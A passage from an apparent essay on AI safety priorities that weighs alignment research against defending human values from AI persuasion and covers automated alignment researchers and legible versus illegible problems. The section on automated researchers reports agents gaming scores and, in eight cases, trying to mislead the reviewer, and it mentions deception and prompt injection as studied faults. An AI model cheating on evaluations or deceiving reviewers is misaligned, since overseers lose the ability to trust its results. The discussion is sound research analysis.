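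This is a good objection to relying on Alice's AI to restrain her, since she could choose another AI. It is weaker against a defence for Bob. He may well want protection, and his AI may try to provide it, but the AI still has to be able to tell manipulation from a good argument. Dai's examples of useful technical work, such as making AI as helpful with philosophical questions as with technical ones, were aimed at this kind of ability.

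Dai also thought that social measures depended on technical research. Policymakers would not accept a drastic measure, such as a long delay to AI, unless someone showed that less drastic ones would fail. Researchers would have to either solve the technical problem or try hard enough to argue convincingly that it was too difficult. Because political movements and agreements take a long time, Dai thought this alone made the technical work urgent, even for someone who expected a social solution.

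Motivation research is also worth less if values are harder to protect. Suppose there is a 20% chance that badly motivated AI will destroy all the value of the future. If people avoid that but then lose 20% of the value through corrupted values, removing the first danger saves an expected 16% of the total. If they would lose 80% through corrupted values, it saves only 4%. Dai argued that in a case like the second, it could be better to gather evidence for delaying AI. Shah agreed that it was important to understand how difficult these problems were. He felt quite stuck on the technical side, but said he had not tried hard enough to call the problem too difficult.

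Conversely, protecting people's values achieves little if an unaligned AI takes control. Each kind of work is worth more when the other is likely to succeed, which is a reason to do some of both.

### Who should do the work

The most important problem for the field may not be the best one for a particular person to work on. Christiano said he was unlikely to work on value change unless he became much more pessimistic about what he could achieve on alignment. He was one of the main people developing what he considered the most plausible approach to intent alignment, and he had built up intuitions about it that he could not easily pass on. But he said he would gladly fund and engage with work on value change.

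Shah similarly thought that if he became much more pessimistic about coordination, he might change his advice to others but not his own job, because his strength was technical research. He also found it harder to publish papers on the subject.

These are good reasons for each of them, but if every qualified person reasoned the same way, nobody would work on the problem. Dai pointed out that the first people to enter the field would probably have to be existing alignment researchers, but he did not try hard to recruit Christiano. He mainly wanted Christiano and others to stop discouraging newcomers with statements like "motivation contains the most urgent part", and both Christiano and Shah agreed to be more careful.

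Some work may help with both problems. Christiano favoured research on debate and factored cognition for philosophical questions, and thought it would also help with alignment. Dai found this reasonable, but noted that some directions within that research would do more for motivation and others more for protecting values.

### Leaving the problem to future AI

Shah suggested in another discussion that researchers who hoped to improve safety in step with AI's abilities could leave flaws in human values for later. Dai thought this made sense as a plan, but wanted researchers at least to acknowledge that the problem existed and that someone would have to solve it.

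In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) examined a more general version of the idea, in which a sceptic says that alignment is the only problem worth preparing for. The sceptic argues that if superintelligent AI is badly misaligned, it will take over and nothing else will matter, and that if it is aligned, people can use it to solve every other problem.

They accepted that leaving a problem for future AI to solve is sometimes right. If AI will soon be far better at discovering drugs, people who search for them by hand today will contribute little after it arrives. But they thought preparation was still worthwhile if a problem arises before AI can solve it, or if the best chance to deal with it disappears early. Early work could also make AI's help available sooner or improve its advice.

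All of these could apply to manipulation. Alice might have an AI that is good at persuasion before Bob has one that is good at defending him. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a similar example, in which AI disrupts society's ability to reason before people can use AI to manage the disruption.

Limits on persuasion could also become harder to agree on once Alice knows that her AI is the more persuasive one. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar point about countries racing to build superintelligence. Before the outcome is known, each country might prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power to a 20% chance of all of it, but the winner would have no reason to share.

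Training people and building institutions can take years, even with excellent AI advice. Leaders may not trust the advice, or may accept only the parts they already like. Developers are also deciding now whether AI advisers will flatter users or encourage them to question their views, and these decisions might carry over to much more capable advisers.

Even so, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect "human preference-shaping technology" to come late and see limited value in preparing for it now, although they want at least some people to develop expertise. They do list epistemic disruption, meaning damage to people's ability to form accurate beliefs, among the problems that need preparation. Alice's campaign could fall under either heading. If her AI argues with Bob and misleads him, the campaign looks like epistemic disruption. A technology that could reliably give people whatever preferences its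 owner chose might come much later, but by then someone who had won power through persuasion might be directing the AI that was supposed to solve the problem.

### What automated researchers can do

Whether people can leave a problem to AI depends partly on the kind of research AI can do. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten known faults in language models, each of which already had public tests. The faults included deception, giving in to users' mistaken beliefs, and following instructions hidden in the material a model reads.

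The automated researchers were agents built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five tests and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents shared their results and tried again. They never saw the test questions, and the evaluators held back another test to check whether the improvement was real.

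For all ten faults, the best method also improved the model's score on the test the agents did not know about. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%.

The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing the results, while the agents' best score came from roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison between humans and agents. They suggest that people choose or build the tests, AI looks for promising methods, and people refine those methods. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

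In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, this version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour. The released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

These results support leaving some alignment work to AI, but they are much less encouraging about manipulation, because the agents improved by trying many methods and seeing which scored best. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that without a test, the agents have nothing to improve against, and that the results may not extend to open-ended research that people find hard to supervise. Under their division of labour, humans would have to supply a test that distinguishes manipulation from good argument, which is the part of Bob's defence that nobody knows how to provide.

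Chen and colleagues found that, even with tests, the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the winning methods involved cheating. A reviewer could catch such behaviour by checking the agent's code and reasoning against clear rules, but it would be much harder to catch an AI that had learned to make a weak moral argument sound convincing.

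*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why success may not carry over. It distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts can reliably agree on whether an answer is correct, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard. People can supervise some fuzzy tasks well, such as recognising a bus in a photograph. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement is systematically wrong, because an AI that learns from human approval of such work will tend to make the mistakes that people are least likely to notice.

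They write about alignment research, but judging the moral arguments that reach Bob also seems to be the dangerous kind of fuzzy task. Later experiments can correct a mistaken theory in physics, but there may be none that would show Bob he had accepted a bad moral argument.

An AI trained on easier problems might still become good at philosophy. Bowkis and colleagues discuss this possibility for alignment research, and note that if nobody can judge answers to the harder problem, nobody can directly measure whether the skill has carried over. They suggest practising on tasks that experts can judge but others cannot. This could help researchers build an AI that detects misleading statistics or hidden coordination between accounts. It would help less with arguments about how Bob should live, because experts disagree about those too.

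So Chen and colleagues' results give little reason to expect AI to solve the philosophical part of the problem in time. They may even be a reason to move people to that part. If AI can soon do much of the measurable work on motivation, an extra person will add less there, just as an extra person would add less to a search for drugs if AI could do much of the searching.

However, parts of motivation research are also hard to measure. Someone has to decide whether all the evidence together shows that a new AI is safe, and Bowkis and colleagues warn that this judgement could be badly wrong even if every individual study is correct. For example, ten studies might look like strong evidence but all depend on the same false assumption. It may therefore make more sense to prioritize work that is hard to test, whether it concerns motivation or manipulation, than to rank one whole problem above the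 other.

### Legible and illegible problems

Dai later proposed ranking problems by whether decision-makers can see them. In his November 2025 post *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, he called a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers could understand it well enough that they would be unlikely to deploy an AI until someone had solved it. Illegible problems are obscure or easy to overlook, so leaders may deploy an AI before anyone has solved them.

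Dai argued that work on highly legible problems could have little value or even do harm. Suppose leaders are waiting for a solution to deception, which will take ten years, and the defence of human values will take fifteen. If extra researchers solve deception in six years, leaders will deploy the AI four years sooner, when the work on defence is less than half finished. But if researchers convince leaders that the defence matters, the leaders will wait for that too. He therefore thought that making an illegible problem highly legible was almost as good as solving it.

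The faults that automated researchers can fix already have public tests, so they are probably among the more legible problems. If AI fixes them quickly and leaders take this as permission to go ahead, there will be less time to work on the other problems.

The argument assumes that leaders will wait, which several commenters on the post doubted. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to push companies to deploy even if someone clearly showed them a 20% chance of catastrophe. If leaders in the earlier example would deploy after eight years whatever happened, solving deception in six would not shorten the time available and would make the AI safer.

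Dai also considered a reply, which he attributed to Christiano, that progress on a legible problem may be necessary for progress on a less legible one. For example, researchers may learn how to align much more capable models by aligning present ones. This seems partly true of manipulation, since Bob's AI can hardly defend him if it deceives him itself. But the reply supports only the legible work that the defence needs.

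Another commenter asked which philosophical problems people need to solve before they have a highly capable AI that they can still correct. The commenter also recognised that waiting poses a problem, because someone has to decide when and how to correct the AI, and public pressure might replace right answers with wrong ones. If Alice can influence the public, the ability to correct the AI gives her another way to control it.

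The risk of manipulation has become easier for decision-makers to understand since 2018, at least in part. Google DeepMind and the European code of practice both treat harmful manipulation as a serious risk, and large persuasion trials have produced numbers that leaders can understand. A slow change in what people care about is still harder to show. An experiment that measured it over several months could be valuable even if it suggested no defence, because it would give decision-makers definite evidence to respond to. It might also show that the effects fade, which would be a good reason to have people work on other problems.

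Dai was not confident that such efforts would be enough. In *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize*, written a few days later, he listed the problems he had tried to explain over the years and admitted feeling somewhat hopeless about making all of them clear to the relevant people. One source of hope was that future AI advisers might understand them. But many of the problems are philosophical, so the advisers would have to be good at philosophy, and Dai thought this need was also still largely unclear to those people and neglected.
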